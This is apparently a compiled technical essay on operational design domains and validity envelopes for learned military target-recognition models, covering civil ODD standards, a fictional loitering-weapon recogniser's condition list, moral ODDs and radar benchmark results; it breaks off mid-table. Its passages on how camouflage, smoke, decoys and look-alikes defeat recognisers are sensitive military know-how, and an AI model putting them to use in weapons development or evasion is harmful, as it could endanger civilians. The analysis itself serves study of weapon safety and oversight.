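# Operational design domains and validity envelopes for learned targeting models

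## Operational design domains and learned targeting models

A learned targeting model is software that has learned from examples to detect, classify or identify possible military targets in sensor data. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades under the name automatic target recognition (ATR), which covers both learned software and software built on hand-written rules. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system, usually written as a list. For a targeting model, the list would include terrain, weather, target type, sensor and viewing angle. A learned model needs such a list because it is reliable only in conditions like those in which it was trained and tested, and an officer who launches a weapon that uses the model cannot tell from the software what those conditions were.

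Some targeting models advise a human operator, and others are part of autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) describes the standard view that such weapons can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses a definition of this kind in its Directive 3000.09. The definition includes landmines and anti-radiation missiles, and many of the weapons it covers contain no learned software. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* gives the example of Phalanx and Goalkeeper, ship-defence systems from the 1970s that fire on incoming objects whose angle of approach and speed fall between limits set by operators. Anyone can read those limits, but a learned model's criteria are contained in a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which vehicles the model will recognise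 in which weather. A stated ODD partly substitutes for the readable limits of the older weapons.

### From sensor data to a score

A loitering weapon is a munition that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives onto it. In this fictional example, the weapon uses an infrared recogniser to look for one class of tracked military vehicle. The recogniser's camera measures heat radiation and produces an image as a grid of numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. Early layers typically respond to simple features such as edges and warm spots, while later layers respond to arrangements of these features, such as a hot engine deck between two tracks.

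The network then marks out boxes in the image that may contain a vehicle, which is the detection step. For each box it computes a single number z, and a fixed formula turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2.2 gives a score of 0.9. If the designers set the threshold at 0.9, the recogniser reports every box scored 0.9 or higher as the target class and drops the rest. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more missed vehicles. Only a comparison with known cases can show whether the score can be read as a probability, with boxes scored 0.9 containing the vehicle nine times in ten.

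The weights come from training. Engineers collect images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights w to make the average error on them small:

minimise (1/n) Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_w is the network and L measures how far its answer is from the label. Each term in the sum comes from a collected image, so a condition missing from the collection adds no term, and training does not directly optimize the model's accuracy in that condition. The model may still do well there if what it learned elsewhere carries over, but training does not ensure that it will.

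Accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the conditions in which it is used. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the recogniser finds 95% of vehicles in dry weather and 80% in moderate rain. If one tenth of the test images show rain, the testers will report an accuracy of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5%. In a month when it rains half the time, the same model will find 87.5%. Both figures are correct, but each is incomplete unless the conditions are given, just as a car's braking distance is incomplete without the speed and road surface.

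### The operational design domain in driving and in targeting

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from automated driving, and its usual definition comes from J3016, a document published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The first edition, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), covered systems that perform the whole driving task during a given "driving mode or trip", so it already included the idea that a car might drive itself only in some circumstances. The 2018 edition, as reproduced by AVSC (2020), an industry safety consortium, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a given driving automation system, or a feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". Those conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence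 or absence of certain traffic or road features. The current edition, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes two levels of automation as driving "under defined conditions" and only the highest level as driving in all conditions in which humans can drive.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines the ODD mathematically. The surroundings are described by attributes, such as road type, presence of pedestrians and speed, with sets of possible values D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of these values, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ, and the ODD is a subset of it. An ODD specification picks out that subset with a finite list of statements, each comparing one attribute with one value. In Shakeri's example, a system may operate only on motorways,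 where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h, so the statements include road type = motorway and pedestrians = false.

The specification of the example recogniser has eight lines.

| Operating condition | Declared limit |
|---|---|
| Target | one class of tracked military vehicle |
| Terrain | open temperate farmland |
| Time | day and night |
| Visibility | at least 3 km |
| Rain | up to 4 mm/h |
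| Snow cover | none |
| Range | 0.5 to 2 km |
| Look-down angle | 20 to 50 degrees |

All eight must hold at once. A single line can still cover widely varying conditions. With a fixed lens, a vehicle at 0.5 km covers sixteen times as many pixels as the same vehicle at 2 km. If range means the straight line from camera to vehicle over flat ground, the last two lines together allow the weapon to fly anywhere between about 170 m and 1,530 m above the target. The lines stated in words are less precise than those stated in numbers. Shakeri complains that the SAE definition leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so different teams can read it differently. "Open" farmland has the same defect, because it is unclear whether fields with a hedge every hundred metres qualify.

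For cars, AVSC lets the manufacturer decide what the ODD includes, apart from limits that regulators impose, and adds that a third party cannot determine a vehicle's complete ODD through testing. The ODD records a design decision. A ministry that buys the recogniser could learn from tests that it fails in sleet, but not what its makers meant it to do. The ODD also applies to the whole system. Shakeri points out that a vehicle's ODD changes whenever its sensors or design change, so a recogniser with a new camera needs a new ODD even if its software stays the same.

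### What engineers designed for, what testers covered, what the weapon meets

An ODD describes where designers intend a system to work, but it is not evidence that the system works there. The validity envelope is the part of the ODD that testers have covered, with a stated error rate and a stated confidence in that rate. Suppose testers flew the recogniser in dry weather and in rain of up to 2 mm/h, and concluded with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one vehicle in ten. The validity envelope then stops at 2 mm/h, although the ODD runs to 4 mm/h. The envelope also applies to only one fixed version of the software. Lundgren and Wood note that weapons that keep learning in the field almost certainly could not undergo the testing required to field them lawfully.

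BSI (2023), the British standards body, takes the term *target operational domain* from ISO 34503, a standard for describing road conditions. The term means the real-world conditions a system may experience during deployment. BSI adds that these may include conditions outside the ODD. If a unit takes the recogniser to a river valley in November, fog will cut visibility below 3 km on some mornings and snow may lie by the end of the month. The unit can rely on the test results in clear air with 1 mm/h of rain, but at 3 mm/h it is relying on the designers, and once snow covers the fields it can rely on neither.

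People easily mistake a tested system for one that has been tested in the conditions where they will use it. Schraagen describes a coalition commander who must decide whether to use a system that another country developed. The commander asks whether it has been thoroughly tested, and the experts say yes. Their answer may be honest but of little use, since the tests may not have represented the commander's conditions. Schraagen sees the same problem with self-driving cars, which developers have tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona, and suggests that the gap between peacetime tests and war may be wider still. One good reason to think so is that the crew of a tracked vehicle has a strong incentive to disguise it, whereas pedestrians have no reason to hide from a car's sensors.

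### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. It has two main forms, which cause models to fail in different ways.

Covariate shift changes how known classes look. Suppose nearly all the thermal training images show vehicles that had been running, with hot engines and warm tracks. An enemy unit parks at dusk, switches off its engines and hangs thermal netting over the hulls. By midnight the engine decks are close to the temperature of the ground. The correct label is still the target class, but the pixel values have changed, so the recogniser will probably miss some of the vehicles.

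Semantic shift introduces classes that the training data did not contain. On farmland, for example, a tracked excavator might be digging a drainage ditch. If no excavator appeared in training, the recogniser has only learned a boundary between the target vehicle and whatever else was in the images. It has no output for "unlike anything in the training set", so it places the excavator on one side of that boundary or the other. Because the excavator has tracks, a hot engine and a boxy hull, it could well score above 0.9 as a target, and the result would be an attack on a civilian machine and its driver.

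The excavator can appear on a dry, clear day at a range of 1 km, within all the declared limits on weather, terrain and geometry, so a list of such limits gives little protection against semantic shift. Shakeri's driving example addresses this by also restricting what else may be present, in that case by excluding pedestrians. The recogniser's list names the target class but does not mention other tracked machines, a gap that would be easy to overlook because the rest of the list is so definite.

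### Launch envelopes and learned envelopes

Armed forces have long experience with missile launch envelopes. A launch envelope is the set of launch conditions (range, altitude, speed, angle to the target) from which a missile can physically reach its target. A recogniser's validity envelope differs from a launch envelope in what happens between the tested points, so it can't be treated as another chart of the same type.

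Engineers derive a launch envelope from equations for thrust, drag, gravity and the turning ability of the airframe. Test firings check the equations and supply values for the constants. If the missile reaches its target from 5 km and from 10 km at the same altitude and speed, nobody needs a separate firing for every kilometre between, because the equations describe how its behaviour changes with range. More formally, if a quantity g cannot change faster than some known rate L, then a test at point a limits its value at any other point x:

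|g(x) − g(a)| ≤ L · |x − a|

Physical forces can change abruptly. Drag, for example, rises sharply near the speed of sound, but engineers know where to expect this and can run extra tests there.

No equation links a learned model's error rate to rain or viewing angle. The recogniser might find 95% of vehicles at look-down angles of both 20 and 50 degrees but do badly at 35 degrees. At 20 degrees the camera records mostly the flank and the running gear, while at 50 degrees it records much more of the engine deck. If the training images came from two flight profiles, one near each of these angles, the network may have learned separate cues for flanks and decks that work poorly when both are only partly visible. Mathematicians can calculate a rate L for a neural network, but it applies to changes in pixel values rather than to degrees or millimetres of rain, and for networks of practical size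 it is usually too large to rule anything out.

Interpolation can still be useful. Recognition often degrades gradually as conditions worsen, so a tester may reasonably fit a curve through the results. But the curve only describes a pattern observed in one trained model. The tester has to check it at intermediate conditions, and it may no longer hold after the model is retrained.

### The moral operational design domain

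The ODD entered the debate on human control of weapons because people exercise much of that control before launch, when they set the limits within which the weapon will act. Schraagen argues that humans exercise control chiefly at this stage, by specifying the tasks, conditions and constraints. Eggert objects that programming a weapon in advance does not put its later choice of individual targets under human control. Schraagen replies that a weapon that chose targets outside human control could not have been properly tested, and that commanders would not accept it. For a learned model, this reply holds only under the conditions covered by its tests. Eggert's objection still applies outside the validity envelope, and Schraagen's own remarks about unrepresentative tests suggest that models will operate there fairly often.

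The phrase "meaningful human control" arose in the same debate. It refers to the principle that humans should keep control of autonomous systems and moral responsibility for what those systems do. Critics have called it ill-defined and of little help to designers. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to make it usable by starting from two conditions in earlier philosophical work and deriving four properties that engineers can work towards. The *tracking* condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand what it can do and what its effects may be. The first of the four properties is that the system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stays within it.

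A technical ODD covers what a system can do, and a moral ODD adds what it ought to do. The paper illustrates the difference with a hammer, which can serve as a weapon but ought to be used on nails. Its worked cases are automated cars and hiring software, but the distinction is easy to apply to weapons. If the example recogniser is over a farmyard in July, in dry air, 1 km from a vehicle of the right class and at an angle of 30 degrees, every line of its technical ODD holds. An attack may still be wrong if the vehicle stands against the wall of an occupied house, because none of the eight lines covers the house. Conversely, the same vehicle alone in a snow-covered field may be a proper target, but the recogniser is not fit to find it.

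Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require designers to define the moral domain explicitly and to build in ways of keeping the system inside it. To define the domain, designers describe the elements of the environment, then use literature, past cases, interviews and workshops to find out which moral reasons bear on them. The paper's examples for the physical part of the domain are geofencing and flight envelope protection, which prevents a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its operating limits. A loitering weapon could adopt both fairly easily.

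The moral part of the domain is hard to define this way. The paper considers probabilistic guarantees on outcomes but concedes that they might not hold in practice. Moral considerations do not reduce to quantities and people disagree about them, so the boundary is blurred and people must judge in context whether a system is inside it. A rain gauge can show that rainfall has passed the 4 mm/h limit, but no instrument can measure the moral significance of the house beside the vehicle. The paper therefore assigns decisions about departing from the moral domain to humans who know their responsibility, including the decision not to use the system at all in some contexts.

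## Adapting road-vehicle condition lists to military use

Anyone who writes an ODD for a weapon needs an agreed vocabulary of conditions. Road-vehicle engineers already have one in ISO 34503, an international standard published in August 2023. It contains a taxonomy (a tree of named conditions) and rules for writing statements with it. ISO meant it mainly for cars that drive themselves only in some conditions. Weapons are outside its scope, so their designers can borrow the method but cannot claim to comply with the standard.

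### What the civil standards supply

The tree has three main branches. *Scenery* covers things that stay in one place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A lifting bridge counts as scenery because its location is fixed, even though its state changes. *Environmental conditions* covers weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. *Dynamic elements* covers things that move, including the automated vehicle itself. In the example recogniser's list, farmland is scenery and rain is an environmental condition. The tracked vehicle is a dynamic element, a category in which ISO expected cars and pedestrians.

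Each branch divides into finer attributes, and naming a broad attribute includes everything beneath it. ISO's example is a car that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, so its makers have to specify rain at that level of detail. The recogniser's declared limit of 4 mm/h has to be given as a number, because "rain" would include a cloudburst and "light rain" would exclude rain between 2.5 and 4 mm/h.

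ISO counts everything inside a zone as part of the ODD unless the author excludes it. This default is convenient for a shuttle in a port but hazardous for a weapon, because an author who defines the ODD only as a box on the map has declared the recogniser fit for every barn, greenhouse and combine harvester inside it.

The definition format provides for inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements, and it calls for objective boundaries and human-readable wording. A conditional statement makes one limit depend on another condition, as in ISO's example of a car with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. The recogniser's eight limits form a box, and even the worst corner of the box (2 km range, 4 mm/h of rain, 3 km visibility, 20 degrees) is inside the ODD. If the recogniser's makers knew that rain and long range were much worse together than apart, they could exclude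 that corner by writing "range up to 2 km, or up to 1.2 km when rain exceeds 2 mm/h". An author can also add a time qualifier, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes.

The ISO standard does not cover basic test procedures for the attributes or requirements for monitoring them, and this gap matters later in a weapon's life. It does require ODD authors to define attributes so that the vehicle can detect whether it is still inside its ODD. They must therefore choose measurable conditions, but the standard does not specify how accurately or how often those conditions must be measured.

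The 2020 edition of PAS 1883, a British document, set out a taxonomy that informed ISO 34503. The new edition serves as a guide to the ISO standard. According to BSI (2025), it explains the grammar further, adds examples and drops the content that ISO has superseded. The scope on the project page for BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* included detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time, and extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users. The rainfall examples would also help someone writing an operational design domain for a weapon, because a shower can cover the target area while the air around the weapon is dry, and a limit of 4 mm/h means little unless it specifies where the rain is measured and over what period it is averaged.

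Software can check a condition list only if the list is machine-readable. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, point out that existing taxonomies typically rely on natural language. They rewrote the ISO tree in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuration files. In their template, lane width has a default of 2.7 m and must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 m. The direction of travel has no default, so whoever fills in the template has to choose left or right. A weapon's template could also leave out defaults for every safety-critical line, because people can accept a default without noticing.

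In April 2025, ASAM, an association that standardises tools for automotive development, released OpenODD 1.0.0, a shared format for ODDs. ASAM (2025) describes it as a data model that engineers can write as a spreadsheet or in several programming formats, and convert between them. It can also describe the target operational domain and current conditions in the same terms as the ODD, so engineers can compare them line by line.

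### Restrictive and permissive lists

Every author must decide what silence means. Under a restrictive definition, as Skoglund and colleagues explain, the ODD includes only what the author lists. Under a permissive definition it includes everything except what the author excludes. Let a situation x have a value xᵢ for each attribute i. Let Aᵢ be the values that the author lists as allowed, and Bᵢ the values the author lists as excluded:

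restrictive: x is inside if xᵢ ∈ Aᵢ for every i

permissive: x is inside if xᵢ ∉ Bᵢ for every i

If the author writes nothing, both sets are empty for every attribute, so no situation passes the restrictive test and every situation passes the permissive one. ASAM describes a blank ODD this way in the concept paper that preceded its standard. Read literally, a restrictive list that omits dust would exclude even clean air, because "no dust" is also an unlisted value. One draft syntax in the concept paper deals with this by holding every unmentioned attribute to its default value. A sensible default for dust would be "none".

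For a weapon, permissive and restrictive lists differ most when the author forgets a condition, such as smoke. Under a permissive list, an officer may correctly conclude that the recogniser's ODD includes smoke, although nobody designed or tested it for that. Under a restrictive list, the same omission rules out using the weapon in smoke. A missed opportunity can have serious consequences in war, but this mistake is easier to discover and correct because a unit that cannot use its weapon will report the problem. This is a good reason to make weapon lists restrictive.

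Even a restrictive list can only exclude values of attributes that exist in its taxonomy. If smoke is not one of the attributes, a smoky field and an otherwise identical clear field have the same attribute values, so the ODD must include both or neither. ASAM concedes that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, so an ODD can be complete only relative to the taxonomy its author chose. An ODD built on an unmodified road taxonomy cannot exclude decoys, even if it is marked "restrictive", because the taxonomy has no attribute for them.

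### What farms, ships and aircraft had to add

Engineers in other fields have already extended the road list. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025) does so for autonomous farm machines. Because these machines change the conditions they work in, while cars leave the road largely unchanged, the paper adds a *process* category containing condition-dependent variables. Each variable has a starting value, a trigger and an end value. For example, crop height starts at 70 cm and drops to 20 cm when the cutter bar passes.

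Weapons change their surroundings too. If a unit sends four loitering weapons against four vehicles in one field, the first hit may fill the field with smoke and leave a burning hull that is by far the hottest object in view. In Felske's notation, the starting value is a clear line of sight, the trigger is the first explosion, and the end value is an obscured line of sight. The other three weapons may then be operating outside the recogniser's ODD, even if the first stayed within it.

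Felske and colleagues also propose a compromise between the two kinds of definition. The list as a whole is restrictive, but once the writer of the list mentions an attribute, everything under it is included unless the writer narrows it further. This avoids having to list every subtype, such as every kind of tractor. For the recogniser, the rule would work tolerably for terrain but would be a poor choice for the target line, where "one class of tracked military vehicle" would include every variant, every kind of damage and every camouflage net.

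Their worked example shows how such a list becomes more restrictive as they consider difficult cases. The list begins with cultivation around the clock on stubble fields in Europe, provided there is no rain, snow or hail. They limit the slope to 10% after considering a scenario in the foothills of the Alps. After considering a scenario with snow already on the ground, they exclude snow-covered and frozen soil, which the condition on falling snow did not cover. They then narrow Europe to Germany because collecting data for all European conditions would be too complex.

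One of their changes is more troubling. They exclude people 2 m or taller after considering a scenario with a very tall person at the edge of the field, because the imagined algorithm might classify such a person as a tree. The example is hypothetical, but it shows a limit of the method. Tall people may still be in the field after they are excluded from the ODD, and the algorithm cannot detect that it is operating outside its ODD. Likewise, if an author added "no tracked excavators" to the recogniser's list, the recogniser would still score excavators as before, so the exclusion would protect an excavator's driver only if somebody else checked that no excavator was there.

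In shipping, Rødseth and co-authors proposed an "operational envelope", which combines the operating conditions with a statement of whether a person or the automation is in control under them, because the two share the work during a voyage. In aviation, Kaakai and co-authors start from the parameters that a learned model receives and classify the kinds of data it may encounter in service, whereas car makers usually work from traffic scenarios. Both additions suit a targeting model, because its operator may take over for part of a mission and a condition such as "open farmland" affects the network only through the pixels in its input.

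### The military delta

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires staff to identify the "military delta" in the ODD of any civil robotic or autonomous system with AI that the ministry buys (paragraph 36). Staff must also test the AI to understand any drop in performance outside the "possibly benign" conditions for which its makers designed it. MOD draws particular attention to the greater potential for malign action by an adversary.

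The delta is easy to express with sets. If C is the civil ODD and T is the target operational domain, the delta is the part of T that lies outside C:

Δ = T \ C

Suppose a defence ministry bought a thermal-imaging drone that farmers use to find young deer in meadows before mowing. Its makers designed it for dry mornings in early summer. Military use would change the values of some conditions already on the civil list, for example from June to November and from no rain to 4 mm/h. Testers can cover these changes by extending their existing trials. Military use would also add conditions that the civil list lacks, such as camouflage and jamming. Testers must first decide what to measure for these and in what units, so the new conditions are much easier to leave out.

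The rule covers only civil systems bought for defence. A recogniser that a contractor developed for a weapon from the beginning has no civil ODD to subtract. For AI in digital systems, which process data and pass information to people or other systems, paragraph 38 says only that the ODD "should" be identified. MOD uses "should" for recommended practice rather than compulsory requirements, which it marks with "must". Working out the delta for a purpose-built weapon would still be useful, with ISO's taxonomy as the civil baseline, because the comparison shows which entries nobody has yet standardised.

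Paragraph 26 says that programmes should adopt civil standards where possible and consult military standards, where they exist, to cover the differences. It does not name a military standard for describing an ODD. The two defence standards MOD names just before it cover the safety of programmable elements and safety management. Felske and colleagues discuss one NATO standard, AMSP-06, which uses terrain type, soil strength, slope, snow and debris to estimate whether a ground vehicle can cross an area. That is a different problem from recognising targets. Neither document mentions a published military counterpart of ISO 34503 for target recognition. Without one, each programme has to write its own military branches, and two allied programmes may well write them differently.

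### What a battlefield adds

Radar engineers started on those branches decades ago. The US research programme MSTAR collected radar images of military vehicles in the 1990s, and engineers who worked with the images sorted operating conditions into target, sensor and environment. Target conditions included the vehicle's version, its attached equipment and whether its turret had turned. Sensor conditions included the radar's downward viewing angle, and environment conditions included the background and anything that partly hid the vehicle. An infrared recogniser needs the same headings with somewhat different entries. Engine heat, for example, affects a thermal image far more than a radar image.

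The most conspicuous gap in road taxonomies is the lack of a heading for the target. Vehicles of one class come in several versions, and crews add armour, cages, nets and branches. Damage also changes the image. A burnt-out hull may stay warm for hours, and a weapon that dives on it is wasted or, worse, could kill survivors or medics beside it.

The next entries are objects that resemble the target. They include civilian objects, such as a tracked excavator, and protected ones, such as an ambulance built on the same chassis as the target vehicle. A red cross painted on the ambulance's hull is usually at about the same temperature as the paint around it, so a thermal camera may not show it.

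The mix of civilian and military objects is an operating condition even when no individual image changes. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the recogniser reports 95% of target vehicles and wrongly reports 2% of tracked civilian machines. In winter the search area holds 10 targets and 5 civilian machines. The recogniser makes on average 9.5 correct reports and 0.1 false ones, so 99% of its reports are right. At harvest time there are 500 civilian machines in the same area:

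10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct reports

500 × 0.02 = 10 false reports

More than half of the reports are now wrong, although the weather is fine, the software is unchanged and both of its error rates are what the testers measured. The two seasons would be equivalent under an ODD that leaves out the density of civilian machines.

Obscurants fit under ISO's heading for airborne particles, but a condition taken from a civil list can mislead when applied to them. Weather stations measure visibility in visible light. Smoke that hides a vehicle from the eye may let much of the vehicle's heat radiation through, and armies also make smoke from particles chosen to block infrared. The recogniser's condition "visibility at least 3 km" could therefore be met at the nearest weather station while a smokescreen blocks the camera completely.

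Jamming fits loosely under the civil heading of connectivity. It affects the recogniser indirectly, because a weapon that loses its satellite position may be unable to determine whether it is still over the declared farmland, and its estimate of range may be wrong. No civil heading covers deception, such as an inflatable decoy with a heater inside that produces the image the network learned to look for. An annex to the ISO standard partly covers sensor wear, since it deals with conditions inside the vehicle. But a munition may spend years in a crate before its only flight, so faults such as a scratched lens or a drifting detector should have their own entry.

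Military use changes the whole method because the opponent chooses some of these conditions. Skoglund and colleagues note that defining an ODD often involves excluding the long tail of improbable situations once the remaining risk is low enough. That is reasonable on a road, where the frequency of a rare situation doesn't depend on whether engineers planned for it. But an enemy unit that learns that nets defeat the recogniser will put them on every vehicle within weeks, and a condition present in 1% of the test images may then apply to most of the targets.

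### The recogniser's ODD, line by line

The full list below is restrictive and keeps all eight declared limits. Two are now more exact, with a minimum spacing between hedges for "open" farmland and an averaging period for the rain limit. The added values, like the recogniser, are fictional. Lines marked "civil" can come from a road taxonomy. For lines marked "adapted", the taxonomy has a heading but not the content, and for those marked "new" it has neither.

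| Operating condition | Written limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Scenery** | | |
| Terrain | open temperate farmland; hedges and tree lines at least 200 m apart | adapted |
| Snow cover | none | civil |
| **Environmental conditions** | | |
| Time | day and night | civil |
| Visibility | at least 3 km | civil |
| Rain | up to 4 mm/h, averaged over ten minutes at the target | civil |
| Smoke and dust | none between camera and target | adapted |
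| Navigation signals | position known to within 20 m; no jamming detected | adapted |
| **Dynamic elements: the target** | | |
| Class | one class of tracked military vehicle | new |
| Added equipment | none, or an armour kit named in the training record; no nets or branches | new |
| Heat | engine has run within the last two hours | new |
| Damage | hull complete and not burnt out | new |
| **Dynamic elements: everything else** | | |
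| Look-alikes | no other tracked machines in the search area | new |
| Protected vehicles | no medical vehicles on the same chassis in the search area | new |
| Civilian traffic | at most five vehicles per square kilometre | adapted |
| Decoys | none in the search area | new |
| **Dynamic elements: the weapon** | | |
| Range | 0.5 to 2 km | new |
| Look-down angle | 20 to 50 degrees | new |
| Camera | named model and software version; lens clean; calibrated within the last year | adapted |

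Four of the eighteen lines in the condition list come almost unchanged from a civil taxonomy, and another five take their headings from it. The other nine are new, and seven of those concern what is on the ground and whether it is a lawful target. The borrowed lines are the ones an author can fill in from weather data or a calendar, so the author may be tempted to stop after writing them.

ISO treats all attributes as equally important, but a weapon's list probably should not. Fallen snow would most likely cause the recogniser to miss vehicles, whereas a medical vehicle that has driven into the search area may be attacked. An extra column giving the worst likely consequence of each breach would show officers which lines to check first.

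### Conditions that resist listing

Several of the conditions added for military use are very hard to verify. A unit can measure rain without knowing whether a vehicle is present, but to confirm that a target's engine ran within the last two hours, it must already have found and watched the target. The same problem applies to damage, added equipment and decoys. A unit that knew for certain that the area contained no decoys would already know most of what it wants the recogniser to determine. Reconnaissance can supply some of this information, but the information goes out of date as soon as vehicles move.

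AMSP-06, as Felske and colleagues describe it, lets users label a terrain input as measured, inferred or notional and attach an estimate of the uncertainty. An author could label each line of the recogniser's condition list the same way. Rain would be measured, civilian traffic might be inferred from yesterday's surveillance, and "no decoys" would often be notional, meaning the planners have assumed it. The labels would keep an officer from giving that assumption the same weight as the rain reading, though they would not make it any safer.

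Other conditions are hard to list because the possibilities are open-ended. An author can name excavators, combine harvesters and tracked snow groomers as look-alikes and still omit a machine that is present. The line in the table avoids this by excluding all other tracked machines, but very little farmland then qualifies in the weeks when farmers are working it. The line also doesn't cover objects without tracks that the network may confuse with the target for reasons no human would guess.

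Some conditions vary by degree, such as how much of a hull branches cover. ASAM's concept paper requires the language to place every situation either inside or outside the ODD, so the ODD's author must set a limit. The table's limit is no branches at all, which is clear but excludes many vehicles that the recogniser would easily find. A limit of "up to 30% covered" would admit more of them, but someone would then have to estimate the coverage from the air.

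Whether a person is a civilian is harder to list as a condition, because it depends on what the person is doing and on their role in the conflict, and a thermal image shows neither. The table therefore counts civilian vehicles but has no entry for people, which leaves their protection to the commander and the orders.

A military condition list cannot include every tactic an opponent might invent, and disclosing it carries a risk that road-vehicle lists do not. ISO expects manufacturers to communicate their limits, and it includes insurers, regulators and local governments among the interested readers. But an enemy can learn from a weapon's ODD which conditions to create, such as nets or smoke. Armies therefore have a strong reason to keep these lists secret, which makes it harder for allies and outside experts to notice that a condition is missing.

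## How recognition accuracy changes when conditions change

The recogniser's eighteen-line condition list does not show how many vehicles the software would miss if one of the conditions stopped holding. Much of the public evidence on such losses comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's path into one detailed image and works at night and through cloud. The percentages in these studies do not carry over to an infrared recogniser, because a radar image depends on how a vehicle reflects radio waves and a thermal image depends on how warm it is. But the studies do show how far a network's accuracy can fall after an almost perfect score in its standard test.

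### MSTAR and the two-degree test

The MSTAR images show ten types of ground vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the ZIL-131 lorry and the D7 bulldozer. Each image is 128 pixels square with one vehicle in the centre. In the test known as standard operating conditions, researchers train a network on images with a depression angle (the look-down angle in the recogniser's list) of 17 degrees and test it on images at 15 degrees. The score is the share of test images the network identifies correctly. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, surveyed the published methods and found an average score of 96.5% in the most common ten-class version of the test. The average was 99.1% in an easier version with only one model each of the T-72 and the BMP-2 infantry vehicle.

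Under extended operating conditions, the test images differ more from the training images. The most common extended test trains at an angle of 17 degrees and tests at 30 and 45 degrees, with only three vehicle types. The surveyed methods averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30 degrees and 76.32% at 45, where the best scored about 92% and the worst 36%. Another test uses versions of a vehicle that were absent from training. In others, researchers alter the images by adding noise up to ten times as powerful as the signal, blanking out up to half of the target, or coarsening the resolution from 0.3 m to 0.7 m. Most methods stayed at around 95% when the resolution changed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, doubt that some of these alterations represent real conditions. Blanking out a patch only removes part of the vehicle's signal, whereas a real tree beside the vehicle also adds its own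 echoes.

The near-perfect scores on the standard test were weak evidence that a network could recognise vehicles under other conditions. The viewing angle differed by only two degrees between training and test images. Eight of the ten classes consist of a single vehicle that appears in both sets, so a network could learn the peculiarities of one T-62 rather than the look of T-62s in general. The test images are also public, so anyone can keep adjusting a method until it does well on them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger for weapons. If developers repeatedly tune a model against tests in temperate Europe, it may get worse in the tropics even though its training data included tropical images. The paper argues this point but reports no measurements of the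 effect.

Another weakness is that every test image contains one of the ten vehicles, so the usual score doesn't measure false alarms. A recogniser could score 99% and still report other objects, such as haystacks, as tanks. MSTAR includes a decoy object, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that most papers leave it out.

### Recognising the field instead of the tank

A network can score well on MSTAR without recognising vehicles at all. Researchers showed in 2004 that the ground around each vehicle looks much the same in the training and test images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a single-author preprint, measured how much a modern network can gain from this. ConvNeXt, a widely used image network, scored 99.1% on the normal images. Shaya then removed the vehicle from every training and test image by blanking out the middle, which left a frame of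 ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still classified 73.3% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Another network, which received the vehicle without most of its surroundings, scored 98.5%.

The vehicle alone is therefore enough for a very high score, and the ground alone is enough for a fairly high one, so the standard test cannot show which of them a network uses. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed trained networks with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It found that the networks had fitted to the background to varying degrees, and that MSTAR normally hides this because the same kind of background appears in the test. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues,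 2023) proposes an extra term in training that reduces the background's influence. This may help, but the standard MSTAR score can hardly confirm it because ordinary networks already reach 99%.

The same thing could happen to an infrared recogniser. Suppose engineers filmed the target vehicle on an army range with gravel tracks and filmed tractors on farms. The network could learn to detect gravel, and it would pass any test on the same range.

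### ATRNet-STAR and the change of scene

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. A radar on a drone took images of 40 types of civilian car, bus, lorry and special-purpose vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles and on two radio bands. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that it counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so there are really about 97,000.

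The main standard test covers all 40 types, and five extended tests each change a single condition. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on all six. The table gives ConvNeXt's accuracy and the range across the ten networks. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

| What changes | Training images | Test images | ConvNeXt | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard test) | random 70% of all images | remaining 30% | 96.0% | 76.4–96.4% |
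| Radio band | X band | Ku band | 88.4% | 60.9–89.2% |
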